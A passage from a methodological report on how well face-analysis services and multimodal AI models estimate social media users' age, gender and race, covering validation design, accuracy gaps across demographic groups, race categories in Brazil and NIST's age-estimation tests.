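| Probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The most probable age is 12. The average of the ages, weighted by their probabilities, is higher:

(0.2 × 11) + (0.4 × 12) + (0.1 × 13) + (0.1 × 14) + (0.2 × 20) = 13.7

Studies differ in how they turn a network's age probabilities into a single result. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) took the weighted average. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) used Clarifai, a commercial service that gives a probability for each age interval, and took the most probable interval. When the network gives a 60% probability that a person is under 13, taking the most probable interval can classify the person as a child, while the weighted average can classify the same person as a teenager. Anyone counting children therefore needs to know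 which method was used.

With general multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, the researcher sends the picture with a written question and gets a written answer. The wording of the question can affect that answer. In *VLAgeBench*, Sajib, Morol and colleagues (2026) told the models to give their best guess if they could not estimate an age. With that instruction, a model could return an age for a cartoon cat. Yang and colleagues allowed the answer "unknown".

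Yang and colleagues also expect such models to label pictures without a face, treating flowers or pets as signs of a woman and cars or sports icons as signs of a man. This would raise coverage, but the extra labels would rest on stereotypes. Researchers who want labels based only on faces should run a face detector first.

### What each tool offers now

The table shows what the main tools return. Entries for the commercial services come from their own documentation, including Face++'s *Face Attributes*. Entries for DeepFace, a free program, and M3, a model for social media profiles, come from *FairDeFace* (2025) and Yang and colleagues.

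| Tool | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | Yes | No longer listed |
| Amazon Rekognition | Lowest and highest likely age | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Face | Only on request | Withdrawn | No |
| DeepFace | A number | Woman or man | Asian, Indian, Black, White, Middle Eastern or Latino Hispanic |
| M3 | Age group | Yes | No |
| General multimodal models | As the prompt asks | As the prompt asks | As the prompt asks |

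Microsoft announced its withdrawal in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022). New customers lost access to age, gender, emotion and several other attributes on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft's reason was that others could misuse the labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. It kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app. Customers whose use Microsoft considers responsible can now apply for age estimates, but not gender estimates. The TikTok study by Medina Serrano and colleagues used Microsoft's service to estimate both, so nobody can now repeat it with the same service.

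Most commercial services dropped race labels earlier. *FairFace* (2019), which introduced a collection of face pictures balanced by race, reports that most providers had already done so, and links this to the need for software to work equally well for every group. Face++ still included ethnicity in its documentation in November 2019, according to *Race and Ethnicity Prediction In The Perspective of AI Ethics* (2019), a blog post by DeepFace's developer. Face++'s current list leaves race out without giving a date or a reason. Some smaller companies still sell race labels, including SkyBiometry, which lists white, black, Asian, Indian and Hispanic.

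Amazon still offers gender labels. It says they are best suited to overall statistics, such as the percentage of women on a social media platform, which is almost exactly how audience researchers would use them. It advises against using them to determine anyone's gender identity or to make decisions that affect a person's rights. This advice makes Amazon's service a reasonable candidate for audience research, but it is not evidence that the percentages will be accurate.

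Price probably helped Face++ dominate the early studies. At the rates Jung and colleagues listed in 2018, analysing a million pictures cost $100 with Face++, $1,000 with Amazon, $1,500 with Microsoft and $4,000 with IBM, before free allowances. Face++ was also the only one of the four that labelled race.

A free program such as DeepFace has two advantages over a commercial service. The pictures can stay on the researcher's computer, whereas Face++ keeps images indefinitely, according to *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*. The researcher can also save the exact version and run it again years later, while a company can change or withdraw its service. Going by Face++'s current description of its service, nobody could now check the race labels in the 2017 YouTube study by sending it the same pictures.

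M3 combines the picture with the user's names and self-description. This suits Twitter better than YouTube, where the researcher would have to look for a self-description on each commenter's channel.

### Four services on Twitter pictures in 2018

Jung and colleagues tested Face++, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft on profile pictures from Twitter. They drew 1,000 pictures at random and asked three online workers whether each showed a face, whether the face was male or female, and which of seven age bands it belonged to. They kept a picture only if it showed a single face and all three workers agreed. This left 592 pictures for gender and 165 for age. They then used 373 of the gender pictures and 94 of the age pictures, without explaining how they chose them.

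The first two rows below show the results. The third comes from IMDb-Wiki, a collection of more than 52,000 pictures of well-known people with recorded birth dates.

| Correct labels | Face++ | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Twitter | 93% | 78% | 98% | 99% |
| Age band, Twitter | 41% | 36% | 36% | 66% |
| Age band, IMDb-Wiki | 34% | 37% | 30% | 45% |

These figures are now mainly useful for judging older studies, including the 2017 YouTube study. IBM has deprecated its service, Microsoft has withdrawn gender estimation and restricted age estimation, and the other two companies have had eight years to change their software. Face++ put most people in the wrong age band, but it did much better than random guessing, which would be right about 14% of the time with seven bands.

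Testing software only on pictures on which three people agree overstates its accuracy. People disagree most about blurred faces, unusual angles, ambiguous appearances and ages near the edge of a band, and software is likely to make more mistakes on the same pictures. Suppose a program correctly labels 95% of 600 easy faces and 65% of 400 hard ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 faces is 83%, but a test on only the easy ones would give 95%.

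The effect must be strongest for age. The workers agreed on the gender of 592 of the 1,000 pictures, so at least that many showed a single face. They agreed on the age band for 165 pictures, or at most 28% of those with a single face. A researcher running the software on real commenters also has to label the other 72% or more.

All three workers can also agree and be wrong. If they all think a 40-year-old looks 30, software that correctly estimates 40 is marked wrong. The test therefore measures how well software matches human impressions. That may be one reason why Microsoft's score fell from 66% to 45% on the pictures with recorded birth dates, although those pictures were also of poorer quality.

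The selection of Twitter pictures may have favoured Face++ in face detection. Face++ found a face in all 467 of them, while each of the other services missed between 6% and 10%. On IMDb-Wiki, it had the lowest detection rate of the four, finding a face in only 62% of pictures, compared with 80% for IBM. If the researchers dropped Twitter pictures in which Face++ had found no face, that would explain both its perfect score and the unexplained cut from 592 and 165 pictures to 373 and 94.

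Another problem with Amazon's service is that it returns a range of ages. The average errors that Jung and colleagues report for the bottom and top of the range imply that it was about 18 years wide. A range from 10 to 28, for example, includes children, teenagers and adults. Researchers have to reduce the range to a single age, usually the midpoint, and the age they choose can affect who is counted as a child.

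Jung and colleagues tested race labelling only with Face++, and only on 100 clear photographs of celebrities, about a third each white, Black and Asian. Face++ labelled 93% correctly. They had no race labels for their Twitter pictures, so they did not measure how accurately it labels ordinary users. The test also left out people who fit none of the three categories.

Some tests are even more likely to overstate the software's accuracy. For *New Job, New Gender?* (2024), ten students looked at 54 pictures labelled with the age and gender that Face++ had assigned, and judged whether each label was acceptable. They accepted every gender label, and only three pictures had an age label that five or more students rejected. Seeing the software's answer first makes people more likely to accept it, and an "acceptable" age can be several years off.

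The researcher should draw the validation sample at random. The raters should not see the software's answers and should be allowed to answer "cannot tell". The researcher then reports accuracy both for all the pictures and for those on which the raters agreed. At an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with 400 pictures and 7 points with 100.

### Testing the label against the user

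The volunteers who checked Face++ for *Who Makes Trends?* could judge whether a label matched the person in the picture, but they couldn't tell whether that person was the user or how old the picture was.

Chakraborty, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) also checked Face++'s labels in *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?*, a study of who shares clickbait on Twitter. They compared the labels with the gender indicated by 3,208 users' names and the age given in their self-descriptions. Gender matched for 84% of users, and the average age error was 5.2 years.

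This kind of test is closer to what an audience study needs, because it also catches old pictures and faces that belong to someone else. But some of the 16% of gender mismatches may be mistakes in reading the names, and an age in a self-description can be as out of date as a picture. The 3,208 users were also unusual, since *Who Makes Trends?* found statements of age in only 0.2% of users' self-descriptions.

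The gender score was slightly lower than the 88% in the volunteers' check. This could be because some pictures show the wrong person, but a gap this small could also be due to chance.

Age scores are even harder to compare between studies. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Face++ chose the right age group for 68% of the pictures, compared with 41% in the test by Jung and colleagues. But *Who Makes Trends?* used four broad groups, one of which ran from 20 to 39, while Jung and colleagues used seven narrower ones. The score rose to 83% when the researchers also accepted the neighbouring group for ages near a boundary. Many ages counted as near a boundary because the margin of error Face++ gave for its estimates averaged 6.5 years.

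### What a face adds to a name

Yang and colleagues' December 2025 test of general AI models is the most detailed recent one on real social media profiles. They searched X for birthday posts with phrases such as "turning 25" to find users whose ages they could verify. Two trained annotators labelled each profile, and a third settled disagreements. All 263 users were adults in the United States who mostly wrote in English.

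The researchers gave the models more information about each user in five stages. The models reasoned step by step and then assigned each user to one of six age bands, one of two genders and one of five racial or ethnic groups.

| Information given | Age band | Gender | Race | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| + self-description | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| + one post | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
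| + two more posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| + profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

Even with everything included, the models got all three attributes right for only half the users. Unrelated errors would produce about this result, since 0.58 × 0.98 × 0.85 is 0.48. A study that reports the share of Black women aged 25 to 34, for example, needs all three labels to be right, so it will misclassify many more people than a reader would expect from the separate accuracy figures.

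Adding the picture did little for gender, because names alone had already scored 94%. In a sample of 263 people, it improved the gender score by about three people, compared with 13 for race and 16 for age. A study of YouTube commenters may therefore not need faces to estimate gender. Every commenter has a display name, but only 4.3% of the Brazilian commenters in the 2017 study had a profile picture with a usable face.

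The 94% figure is too optimistic, however. Annotators used first names as one of their clues to gender, so they and the model partly relied on the same evidence. Excluding ambiguous profiles also raised the figure. A YouTube audience will include many people with names like "dragonslayer2009", and a real study cannot remove them without changing the sample.

The race figures have a similar problem. Annotators judged race mainly from selfies users posted, supported by descriptions such as "Latina mom". Adding the profile picture gave the model the kind of evidence the annotators had used, so part of the rise from 80% to 85% may reflect a closer match to the annotators' judgments of appearance rather than to how users identify themselves.

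The researchers also changed models when they added the picture, which makes the last step harder to interpret. They used GPT-5 for the text but switched to the older GPT-4o because, they say, GPT-5's programming interface did not accept pictures at the time. The paper's tables nevertheless present all the results as GPT-5's. If GPT-4o is worse at interpreting text, the picture contributed more than the table suggests. Running GPT-4o on the text alone would have isolated the picture's contribution. The researchers also never tested a model on the picture alone, which is what an audience study based on faces would use.

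The paper is inconsistent about how many profiles it used to measure accuracy. It describes all 263 as labelled, but also says that annotators labelled a subset of 120 by hand for this purpose. The margin of error around the 58% accuracy for age is about 6 percentage points with 263 profiles and 9 with 120.

Yang and colleagues also compared their approach, which uses a general model, with M3. Both systems used names, self-descriptions and pictures, and chose between three age groups (19–29, 30–39, and 40 or over). The general model got the age group right for 66% of users and M3 for 51%. For gender, the scores were 98% and 94% respectively. A general model is therefore the stronger choice for adult profiles of this kind. The study provides no evidence about children, because neither these three groups nor the six age bands in the main test included anyone under 18.

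### Newer tests of age estimates

General models have done well on standard collections of faces. Sajib and colleagues tested three of them on two collections. UTKFace contains more than 20,000 pictures of people aged 0 to 116, and FG-NET has 1,002 pictures of 82 people at different ages. These are the mean absolute errors in years:

| Model | UTKFace | FG-NET |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.7 |
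| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 7.6 | 4.9 |

All three models date from 2024, and newer models may be more accurate. Neither collection consists of profile pictures. The average errors also don't show that all three models tended to guess too young on FG-NET, by a mean of between 1.9 and 3.7 years.

A model can also score well on a standard collection by recognising people and recalling their ages. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that general models often try to do this instead of estimating age from the face. Google's Gemma 3 gave the actor Will Smith's age as 50 in a picture taken when he was 32. The researchers compared general models with MiVOLO, a specialised program that was probably trained on few pictures of celebrities, and estimated that recognising the person changed the answer by an average of 1.5 years for Gemini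 3 Flash, 1.2 years for Gemma 3 and less than half a year for the four other models.

The effect also occurs with people who are not famous. On FG-NET, which has no celebrities, the errors of two Gemma models formed two clusters, while MiVOLO's formed one. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the Gemma models sometimes misidentified an ordinary person as someone they could recognise. The researchers' method for suppressing this behaviour inside the model reduced age errors by 11% on average. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so someone using a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it.

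Some users have a celebrity as their profile picture, and a model that recognises the celebrity will return a confident age for the wrong person. Recognising people also undermines the distinction between face analysis and face recognition, because a model asked only for an age may also try to identify the person.

Imgrund and colleagues also collected 200 pictures by hand from a video platform, all posted too recently for the models to have trained on them. They degraded these and other pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. Most of the general models gave much steadier answers for celebrities they recognised than for other people. Tests on celebrities can therefore make a model look more robust than it will be on the small, compressed pictures of ordinary commenters.

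Specialised software can also become less accurate on pictures unlike those it was trained on. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023) trained several age estimators on one collection of pictures and tested them on seven. One had an average error of 4.8 years on the easiest collection and 10.8 years on the hardest. Switching to a different estimator changed the error on any one collection by less than two years. The kind of picture made a bigger difference than the estimator, so a researcher will learn more from testing software on the study's own pictures than from a ranking of tools.

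### Requiring two programs to agree

*Wearing Many (Social) Hats* kept only the people to whom two programs gave the same label. This helps most when the programs make different mistakes. If two programs each mislabel 100 of 1,000 faces and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about 10 faces and disagree about 180. The researcher keeps the other 820, of which 1.2% have the wrong label. If the programs share 60 mistakes, they disagree about only 80 faces, and 6.5% of the remaining 920 have the wrong label. High agreement between two programs can therefore mean that both are accurate or that both fail on the same faces.

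*Wearing Many (Social) Hats* shows how many people the rule can remove. Face++ and Microsoft gave the same gender for about 88.5% of pictures with a single face, and their ages were less than ten years apart for about 80%. Of 116,998 users, 104,209 ended up with a usable gender label, but only 62,076 had a usable age group, even though there were just three groups. On a separate set of 5,627 Flickr users, the method gave the correct gender for more than 98% of men and 96% of women.

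That study needed accurate labels because it compared how men and women, and people of different ages, present themselves online. Discarding doubtful cases was acceptable as long as enough people remained in each group. But an audience study reports how large each group is, and the rule can change those figures.

Suppose an audience consists of 600 men and 400 women, and two programs agree on 95% of the men but only 80% of the women. If the researcher keeps only the people on whom the programs agree, 570 men and 320 women remain. Even if every remaining label is correct, women now make up 36% of the sample instead of 40%. The excluded people are those whose faces are hard for at least one program to classify, and they are probably not a random selection, because accuracy differs between demographic groups.

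Age groups also lose people unevenly. The middle group in *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* covered ages 26 to 34, so a small difference between two estimates of someone's age can move them out of it at either end. The same difference would not move a 60-year-old out of the group for 35 and over. For this reason alone, the rule will tend to make the middle group look smaller than it is.

Researchers who want audience shares can still use a second program without discarding anyone. They can label every face with the first program, use the second to find faces on which the two disagree, and have people check a random sample of both the disputed and the undisputed faces. The undisputed ones need checking because they contain the mistakes that both programs make.

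## Gender and race labels: what they mean and for whom they fail

Software that labels gender correctly for 90% of people may be wrong about one person in ten in every group, or about a third of one group and almost nobody else. A difference in error rates between demographic groups is called an accuracy gap. In 2017, Face++ and two of its competitors had very large accuracy gaps. The better tools have since closed most of the gap for gender. For race, people in some groups still get the wrong label more often than the right one, and the right label is not always clear.

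### The *Gender Shades* audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the gender labels that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ gave to official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden) because these parliaments had many women and the two regions' populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

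The researchers grouped people by skin type rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within each category. A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The three lightest types formed one group and the three darkest the other. The researchers labelled gender using names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance.

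These are the percentages of people whom each service mislabelled in April and May 2017:

| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

The paper defines its error rate as the share of *labels* that are wrong, but given the group sizes, it must be the share of *people* who got the wrong label. The paper seems to have swapped the names of two measures.

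Face++ labelled more than a third of the darker-skinned women as men, but hardly any of the darker-skinned men as women. As a result, women made up about 31% of the darker-skinned politicians by its labels, when the true figure was 46%.

Araújo and colleagues published their YouTube study in the same year. If Face++ made similar mistakes on commenters' pictures, it undercounted women, and women made up an even larger majority of commenters than the study reported.

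Official portraits are easier to label than profile pictures, so error rates on YouTube could have been higher. The audit also included few people with medium skin tones, because Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries at the two extremes. It therefore gives little indication of how Face++ performed on the many Brazilians in between.

### What the companies changed

The companies received the paper in December 2017, two months before the press reported its results. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

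The difference in error rate between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

IBM measured its software's error rate for darker-skinned women at 3.5%, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the labels to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence. Audience researchers who discard low-confidence labels will also report lower error rates, but they will exclude darker-skinned women more often than other people, because IBM's software gave darker-skinned women the lowest confidence scores.

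The new versions may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on other pictures. Raji and Buolamwini point out that anyone could rebuild the collection from the details in the first paper, and a company could have tuned its software to those portraits. *Gender Shades* had also shown the companies exactly which groups to work on. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's software and an open-source program on other photographs as well, and found all three generally least accurate for African-American women.

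In June 2020, amid protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to the police, Amazon for at least a year and Microsoft until Congress regulated it.

The updates complicate comparisons of audiences over time. A researcher who used Face++ in 2017 and again in 2019 might find more women among darker-skinned commenters only because the software had improved.

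### Tests from 2026

General AI models now label gender about equally well for men and women, provided they are given enough of the picture. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models on 120 images of women and 120 of men. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 94% of the women and 99% of the men, a difference of six people. Google's smaller Gemma 3n was right about 99% of the women and 98% of the men. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 95% overall on this collection but only 49% on a second one, no better than chance.

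Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, gave nine open models nearly 2,000 pictures, with equal numbers for each of seven racial groups. They used each picture twice, once cropped tightly around the face and once with more of the surroundings. These are the percentages of correct gender labels for four of the models:

| Model | Women, tight crop | Men, tight crop | Women, loose crop | Men, loose crop |
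|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.7% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.1% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| LLaDA-V | 73.1% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| MMaDA | 68.5% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 93.9% |

The last two are diffusion models, a newer type that fills in a whole answer gradually instead of writing it word by word. MMaDA labelled almost a third of the women as men when the pictures were cropped tightly, but the gap disappeared with a looser crop. Researchers should therefore send the whole profile picture rather than a cut-out face. The improvement probably comes from hair, clothes and other details around the face, so the label depends partly on how people dress.

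Free gender classifiers can still fail badly on Black women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on faces made by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. DeepFace recognised only 32.5% of the Black women as women in the older version's pictures and 58.5% in the newer version's. InsightFace, also free, recognised 39.5% and 58.5%. A model trained on the FairFace collection was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race.

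The prompts given to the image generator also affected the labels. DeepFace recognised 64% of the women as female when the prompt asked for an "intelligent" woman, but only 18.5% when it asked for an "unintelligent" one. These faces are not real people, and their "true" gender is only what the researchers requested. Still, all three programs labelled the same pictures, so the choice of program mattered.

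This evidence does not settle whether the best models still mislabel darker-skinned women more often on real profile pictures. Atabuzzaman and Thomas, for example, do not break down their gender results by race. Researchers can check this in their own validation sample if it includes enough darker-skinned women. With 200 of them and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

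### Why the gaps arise

Training data is the best-documented cause. The researchers behind *FairFace* trained the same type of neural network on four collections of faces and tested each version on new pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests. Because only the training pictures differed, so did the likely cause of any difference in the results. These are the percentages of correct gender labels:

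| Trained on | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| UTKFace | 86% | 93% | 80% | 91% |
| CelebA | 96% | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| LFWA+ | 68% | 95% | 43% | 97% |

When trained on LFWA+, the network mislabelled more than half of the Black women. Training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures with more women than men, instead led it to mislabel men more often than women. Who was in the pictures mattered more than how many there were. Trained on only 9,000 FairFace pictures, the network labelled gender correctly 93% of the time on average, compared with 87% when trained on the 200,000 pictures in CelebA.

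All four versions labelled gender less accurately for children. On the Twitter pictures, the FairFace version was correct for 97% of people aged 30 to 49 but only 82% of children under 10. The other three were correct for between 54% and 67% of these children. On a children's channel, the gender labels are therefore least reliable for the intended audience.

Image quality could also contribute, because cameras' default settings often expose lighter skin better. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Face++ made no mistakes on the lighter-skinned politicians but mislabelled 36% of the darker-skinned women. The photographs included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors for them is weak evidence. The 2018 retest is more convincing because Face++'s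 error rate for darker-skinned women fell by about 30 percentage points on the same photographs as in 2017. The photographs therefore already contained enough information to classify more of these women correctly.

Traits that go with darker skin, rather than skin colour itself, may cause the software's errors. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an earlier analysis by Muthukumar, which found that skin type had a minimal effect on gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data. For example, a network trained mostly on women with long hair may label women with very short hair as men. Training data can therefore include many darker-skinned people and still leave a gap in accuracy.

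### Three races, seven races and Brazil

More varied training data solves only part of the problem with race labels, because someone has to choose the categories first. Face++ offered the early studies three categories: Asian, Black and White. The FairFace researchers used seven. They started from the US Census Bureau's categories, treated Latino as a race, and put Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people in separate groups. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few pictures of them.

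Three online workers judged the race of each face, and the researchers accepted a label if at least two agreed. The labels therefore record perceived race, the category an observer assigns from appearance, which may differ from the one the person identifies with.

The first column of results below shows how often the FairFace network agreed with such workers on pictures that people in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela posted on Twitter. The second is for the most accurate model in the test by Atabuzzaman and Thomas. The two columns are based on different pictures, so they are not directly comparable.

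| Perceived race | FairFace network, Twitter pictures | InternVL2.5, loose crop |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 80% |
| Black | 70% | 90% |
| East Asian | 71% | 92% |
| Middle Eastern | 74% | 58% |
| Indian | 49% | 70% |
| Southeast Asian | 47% | 42% |
| Latino | 31% | 54% |

The FairFace researchers justified treating Latino as a race by saying that observers can judge it from a face. Their own network's labels differed from the observers' on more than two-thirds of the Latino faces, which casts doubt on that claim.

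These errors depend on the model as well as on vague categories. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that one model labelled 63% of tightly cropped Latino faces as East Asian, while a closely related model most often labelled them as Indian. If the faces were simply ambiguous, the two models should have made more similar mistakes. An audience study in Latin America could report a large East Asian or a large Indian audience depending on which model the researcher used.

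Researchers can raise the accuracy by leaving out the difficult categories. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the FairFace model labelled race correctly on about 95% of generated faces, but the test had only four categories. It left out Latino and Middle Eastern because earlier studies reported that software often confused them with other groups. On real faces, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports about 90% for the same model, also with four categories. If researchers drop a category when studying a real audience, the software will assign the people in it to the remaining categories.

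Face++ had no label for *parda* (brown or mixed), the largest group in Brazil's 2022 census. The other choices in the census were *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *amarela* (of East Asian descent) and *indígena* (indigenous). About 45% of people chose *parda*, 44% *branca* and 10% *preta*.

Suppose a Brazilian audience matches the census, and Face++ labels everyone who is *branca* or *preta* correctly. The reported audience will be 89% White and 10% Black if Face++ labels all the *parda* viewers White, and 44% White and 55% Black if it labels them all Black. Any split in between is possible, and nobody has published the split that Face++ actually produced.

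The small share of Black commenters in the 2017 study's Brazilian set could therefore partly reflect how Face++ sorted people of mixed race. The meaning of "Black" also matters, because Brazilian statistics often combine *preta* and *parda* into one group, *negra*, which makes up more than half of the population.

Seven categories would not help much, because "Latino" is a US category that could apply to most Brazilians whatever their colour. A study of Brazil needs labels that Brazilians use, and Brazilian raters to test them.

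### Whether a face can show gender or race

Some critics object to gender labels however accurate they are, arguing that gender is how people identify, which a photograph does not record. Software that learns from strangers' judgments can only reproduce those judgments. Keyes made this case against automatic gender recognition in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018). For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed transgender people about the technology. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) also treats gender as self-identified and argues that people should have a say in how such systems classify them.

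In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on Instagram pictures with hashtags such as #transman and #nonbinary. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), the services were right for 98.3% of cisgender women and 97.6% of cisgender men (people whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). They labelled transgender men as women up to 38% of the time. They were wrong about every non-binary person because they offered only two gender labels.

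The hashtags are a good guide to how people identify, but those who use them may not be typical. For instance, someone who tags a picture #transman may be posting about an early stage of transition, when software is more likely to make mistakes.

For a large general audience, these errors barely change the totals. If 10 of 1,000 commenters are non-binary, the software will mislabel all 10, which shifts the shares of men and women by at most one percentage point. On a channel about gender transition, the same errors could make the results worthless. In both cases, a report that divides everyone into men and women implies that the audience included no one else.

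Scheuerman and colleagues would like companies to drop gender labels and describe what is visible, such as "long hair" or "make-up". That would avoid misgendering people, but it would not give audience researchers the percentage of commenters who are women. Researchers who need that figure can at least describe it as a measure of perceived gender and say how many gender categories the software had.

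The objection applies to race as well, because ancestry, family and community all affect how people describe their race, and a picture shows little of this. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, ask the makers of face collections to explain the history behind their categories and how their own background shaped their choice of categories. This is useful even to someone who only wants accurate figures, because in the Brazilian example the choice of categories could change the reported White share from 44% to 89%.

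### When perceived race is the right measure

People who discriminate usually act on what they perceive. A landlord who rejects an applicant after seeing a photograph does not know what race the applicant would report on a census form. A researcher studying the landlord's behaviour therefore needs to know what race the applicant appears to be, and self-identified race could be the wrong measure.

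Airbnb used this reasoning when it set up Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure discrimination against guests in the United States. Hosts could see a guest's first name and photograph, so Airbnb uses the race that people perceive from that name and photograph, and compares how often guests in each group succeed in booking. It does not need to know how guests identify, because it is measuring how hosts treat them.

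*White, Man, and Highly Followed* used Face++ to label 1.67 million American Twitter users by perceived race and gender. White men were 32% of these users but 42% of the 1% with the most followers. Black women were under-represented in that top 1% by 56% and Asian women by 36%. Perceived race and gender are sensible measures here because people deciding whom to follow could see the same profile pictures that Face++ analysed.

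The defence works only if Face++'s labels match what Twitter users perceive. In *Who Makes Trends?*, which used the same data, Face++'s race label matched the volunteers' majority label for 79% of the pictures. The gender labels also vary suspiciously with race. Women made up 53% of the users labelled White and 59% of those labelled Asian, but only 45% of those labelled Black.

This would happen if Face++ labelled some Black women as men, as it did in *Gender Shades* a few months later. An error rate of about 15% for Black women would be enough to hide a true share of 53%. Most people looking at the pictures would presumably not have made that mistake, so the label would be wrong even as a measure of perceived gender.

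A difference in followers doesn't show that users discriminated either, because fame, topic and how often someone posts also affect who gets followed. The study's conclusion that Black men face a "glass ceiling" is particularly doubtful because they were under-represented by 12% among the users who appeared on the most Twitter lists but over-represented by 12% among those with the most followers.

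On YouTube, perceived labels could support claims about how people treat commenters. A researcher could ask whether comments next to a face that looks Black receive fewer likes or more insults, or whether creators reply more often to people who look like men. The raters in the validation sample should then resemble the people whose behaviour the researcher is studying, and see each picture at the size YouTube displays it.

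Perceived labels are much weaker evidence of who the commenters are. They cannot establish that 10% of commenters are Black in the census sense, because census categories are self-reported. Comparing the labels with census figures would mix actual differences in the audience with differences between how people look and how they describe themselves. The labels also cannot show how many commenters are non-binary, or whether a channel reaches people who consider themselves part of a particular community.

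Perceived and self-identified gender coincide for most people, so a tested program can give a reasonable estimate of the share of women among the faces. Estimating race from faces may be tolerable in countries where most people fit a few widely shared categories, but in Brazil a researcher who wants to know how commenters identify has to ask them. In the European Union, a researcher must first check whether the ban on some systems that deduce race from faces covers the study.

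## Age estimates and the difficulty of recognising children

Age, unlike race, has a correct value, and most people's date of birth is on record, so researchers can test age estimates against official documents instead of observers' opinions. The best programs now estimate children's ages more accurately than adults'. But counting children under 13 requires knowing whether each person has turned 13, and an error of a year or two is often enough to get that wrong.

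### How NIST tests age estimates

In the largest test, NIST ran age-estimation programs on about 11 million photographs that US agencies had taken for other purposes (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). Developers volunteer their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The first edition covered six programs, and an update in August 2025 covered 33 from 20 developers. None of them is Face++, DeepFace or a program from Amazon or Microsoft, so the results show what the technology can do but not how accurate the usual research tools are.

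| Image set | Pictures | Ages | Origin | Typical size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 0–99 | US consular offices in Mexico | 252 × 300 |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 17–99 | US police, after an arrest | 480 × 600 |
| Application | 1.1 million | 14–98 | US immigration offices | 300 × 300 |
| Border | 2.7 million | 14–91 | Webcams at US border crossings | 240 × 300 |

The main measure is the mean absolute error. Hanaoka and colleagues add the median error, which a few very bad estimates barely affect, and the share of estimates within a given number of years of the true age.

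NIST also simulates "Challenge 25", a rule under which shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, although the legal limit is 18. It counts a false positive when the software estimates a minor's age as 25 or over. In a study that counts minors, the same mistake is a false negative (a missed minor), which lowers the software's sensitivity. This reversal matters when taking false positive rates from NIST's tables.

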